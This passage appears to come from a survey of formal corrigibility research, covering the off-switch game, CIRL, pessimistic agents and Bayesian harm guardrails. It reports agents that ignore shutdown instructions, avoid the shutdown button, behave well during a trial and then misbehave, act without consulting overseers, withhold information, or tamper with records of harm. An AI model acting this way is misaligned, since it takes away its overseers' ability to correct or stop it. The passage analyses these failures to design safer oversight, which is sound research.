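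*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, so the robot can learn about θ from what the human does.

Finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP. A hypothetical coordinator would know as much as the robot and tell the human in advance what to do for each value of θ. To the coordinator, θ would be part of the hidden state. At every step the robot therefore needs only the current state of the world and its belief about θ.

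In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer from two staples that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each to show that she values them about equally, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

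To learn from her actions, the robot must assume something about how θ affects them. This assumption is its observation model, and even a correct one may leave the robot unsure of θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers people who act as if they were alone and never make mistakes. If one goal has a single best action and another goal has two, one of which is the same action, a robot that starts out considering the goals equally likely will be only two-thirds sure of the first goal after seeing the shared action.

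### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than U or 0, and therefore

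E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the robot's belief allows U to be either positive or negative. This is Good's argument for free information, with the human's decision as the observation.

Suppose an action is worth +2 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth 1.98 − 0.50 = 1.48. Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 1.98, because the overseer stops the action whenever it would do harm.

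Real overseers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the child switch it off. The agent in our example defers only if it believes that its overseer wrongly stops less than about 25% of good actions. If it believes the rate is 30%, deferring looks worth 0.7 × 1.98 = 1.39, so it acts. If the true rate is 5%, deferring would have been worth 1.88, and the agent's regret is 0.40.

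The agent will not discover this mistake from its rewards. It expects 1.48 from acting and gets 1.48 on average, so its prediction error averages zero. Since it never waits, it also never sees how good the overseer's decisions are.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an imperfect overseer allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. An overseer who stops 30% of actions worth 2 has a β of about 2.4, and by this formula would allow an action worth −50 less than once in a billion times. The formula makes mistakes rare when the stakes are high, which is not true of an overseer who fails to recognise a catastrophe.

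Later work varied the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem for a human who may be irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from preferences the human communicates. The paper proves that a robot with a fully rational human never disables its switch, and that a robot with a less rational human leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient in that case, as the agent that expected 30% errors shows.

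### Uncertainty that wears off

An agent gains less from deferring to an overseer as it learns more. If new evidence lowers the probability of harm in our example from 1% to 0.1%, deferring to a perfect overseer adds only 0.05 to the value of acting. The agent now defers only if it thinks the overseer wrongly stops fewer than 2.5% of good actions. If the evidence was misleading, the agent has less reason to defer just when it most needs correction.

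Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, because an agent that has learned everything it can from people no longer has a reason to defer to them.

A designer could keep the agent artificially uncertain, but then it would often propose the wrong action. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

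### When the reward model is wrong

The argument for deference assumes that the agent's prior and reward model are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error breaks this assumption. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an action. One robot in ten has a plus sign where the programmer should have typed a minus sign, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

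The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. Learning the correct value of θ doesn't help, because when θ is 1 the robot raises its estimate to 54 while the true value is −50. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5. The other games score at most 2, so the average cannot exceed −0.6. The fault rate is invented, but even with one faulty robot in 50, the average is only about the same as from always taking the safe action.

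Carey then adds a shutdown button and several possible fixes:

- **An ordinary shutdown instruction.** The faulty robot ignores it because it thinks the risky action is worth more.
- **Hard-coded obedience.** The human orders the safe action and then shutdown. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones shut down for 0, an average of 0.9.
- **Hard-coded obedience with a way around the button.** If the robot can avoid the place where the button works, a faulty robot does so and the losses return.
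- **A large reward for shutting down.** Faulty robots now shut down, but so do working ones, and the game is worth 0.
- **Compensation for shutting down.** The robot receives the reward it would otherwise have expected. This works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if it brings a small gain, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

Testing the robot first may not reveal the fault. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey orders for a trial period and act on its own afterwards only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey imagines a robot whose code treats a good action and a bad one as the same. This robot predicts every order correctly during the trial and then performs the bad action every time.

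Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that can override the rest of the system. The agent should have no incentive to remove this module, even if the agent's prior or rewards are wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but leaves it to future work.

### What the overseer doesn't know

Deference can also disappear when every model is correct and the human is rational. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that may delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

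| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code to run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from the wait that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

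If the assistant could report everything it sees, the human could make every decision with no loss of value. But smaller improvements in what the human sees or what the assistant can tell her can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits for her decision. When she sees the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. They also construct games in which the assistant always waits until it is given one more possible message, and then it hardly ever waits.

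Judged by the payoffs in these games, the assistant is right to act alone. But Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs may leave out things the human cares about, so a higher payoff may not justify less oversight. They also find that more information can lower the payoff if the human ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to wait. An assistant that controlled what the human saw could then have a reason to withhold information.

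These results cover a single round in which asking is free. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Some proposals build in caution by making the agent pessimistic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a prior over world models. The agent adds models to a set, starting with the one it currently considers most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across that set.

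The action's two possible values, +2 and −50, can be treated as two models. The +2 model alone has a probability of 0.99, so an agent with β = 0.95 ignores the −50 model and acts. An agent with β = 0.995 keeps both models, so the action's worst case is −50 and the agent does not act.

A pessimistic agent of this kind seldom explores, so it can ask a mentor to choose an action for it. It asks when it thinks the mentor could do sufficiently better, or when even its best policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking tends to zero.

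Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's models to represent. Whatever the true world μ is, the agent also considers a twin model that behaves identically until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Observations before E can't distinguish the twin from μ, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c. In the leaking factory, the agent couldn't detect harm because no data could separate its models, but here the twin protects the agent because no data before E can rule it out. As long as the agent keeps considering the twin, any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor.

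If the prior gives the true world a weight w, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

This holds even if nobody has told the agent that E is bad. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the agent has more evidence for the true world before it takes over. If this raised w to one half, 1 − β could be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁶.

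The theorem applies to harmless novelty as well as harmful novelty, so the agent also avoids simple new events that would be beneficial. It can still outperform its mentor with familiar actions. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, for example, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

The theorem also permits the disaster E to happen if the mentor takes the final step. The agent could create a situation the mentor has never faced, and the mentor could then cause E by mistake. The mentor therefore has to be safe in every situation the agent might create, as well as in ordinary ones.

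The true world also has to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by using a model class as broad as AIXI's, but the calculations are then intractable, as they are for AIXI.

### Blocking actions that might do harm

A guardrail could check the actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can overrule that member, but a guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any member cannot underestimate the true probability.

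The guardrail ranks theories by their current probability, since some fit the evidence much better than others. It keeps a theory only if that theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then blocks an action if any remaining theory predicts a probability of harm above a chosen limit.

In our example, averaging over the two hypotheses gives a 1% probability of harm, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. A guardrail with α = 0.005 also keeps the hypothesis that predicts certain harm, so it blocks the action.

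Bengio and colleagues prove that if the prior gives the true theory a weight w, and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops off the list. In that case, the highest prediction on the list is at least the true probability of harm in every situation and at every time. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's probability never rises when averaged over the data that theory produces. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls to a fraction δ of its starting value is therefore at most δ.

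With w at one in a million and δ at 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸. A theory with probability one in a hundred million can then block an action. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, a single cautious theory is eventually enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that requires.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten options, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent didn't know which of 1,024 reward vectors was correct. With a small α, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent had few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged over the agent's belief, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward. Each vector had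 a prior weight of about 0.001, so the theorem gives no guarantee when α is larger than that.

Small risks add up over repeated actions here too. Even a guardrail that used the true theory permitted many explosions when it allowed a 10% probability of harm at each step.

The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the agent's list, a condition called realizability. Suppose the Tiger room has an echo that repeats the first sound, but every theory on the list assumes independent sounds with an accuracy between 75% and 85%. After three sounds from the left, the true probability that the tiger is on the right is 15%, but it is only 3.6% under the most cautious theory. A guardrail with a 5% limit would therefore let the agent open the right-hand door, however small α was.

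Records of harm are another weak point. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when someone records it. While the recorder works, both predict the same data, so the data cannot distinguish them. If the recorder fails, the data fit the theory about records better. Bengio and colleagues observe that a guardrail with a small enough α probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail may be able to prevent the first case of tampering.

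They list other open problems, including how to avoid excessive caution and how to compute the beliefs at all. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and the agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates. They also suggest using partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

### Proofs about a model of the world

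*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a broader research programme that could include such a guardrail. A *guaranteed safe* system has a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or something comparable.

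A flawless proof about a wrong model can certify a dangerous plan, an objection that also applies to barrier certificates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety either, because errors in observations, memory, dynamics or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this objection. The model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen. The range of yearly extinction risks for the tiger population is a model of this kind.

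But a designer can be cautious only about possibilities she thinks of, and the echo falls outside any range of accuracies she might consider for the Tiger agent's hearing. The approach is therefore most convincing for systems with limited and well-understood effects. It is much harder to show that a model covers every relevant effect of a system that acts on people and institutions.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience. The agent would refine a predictive model, build a simpler symbolic version for the verifier, measure the error that the simplification introduces, and correct departures from the specification. The paper cites earlier results on parts of this plan, including learned models with measurable error, but presents the whole as a vision for future research. An agent can measure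 its model's error only where it has data, but a designer most needs a guarantee for harmful actions the agent has never tried.
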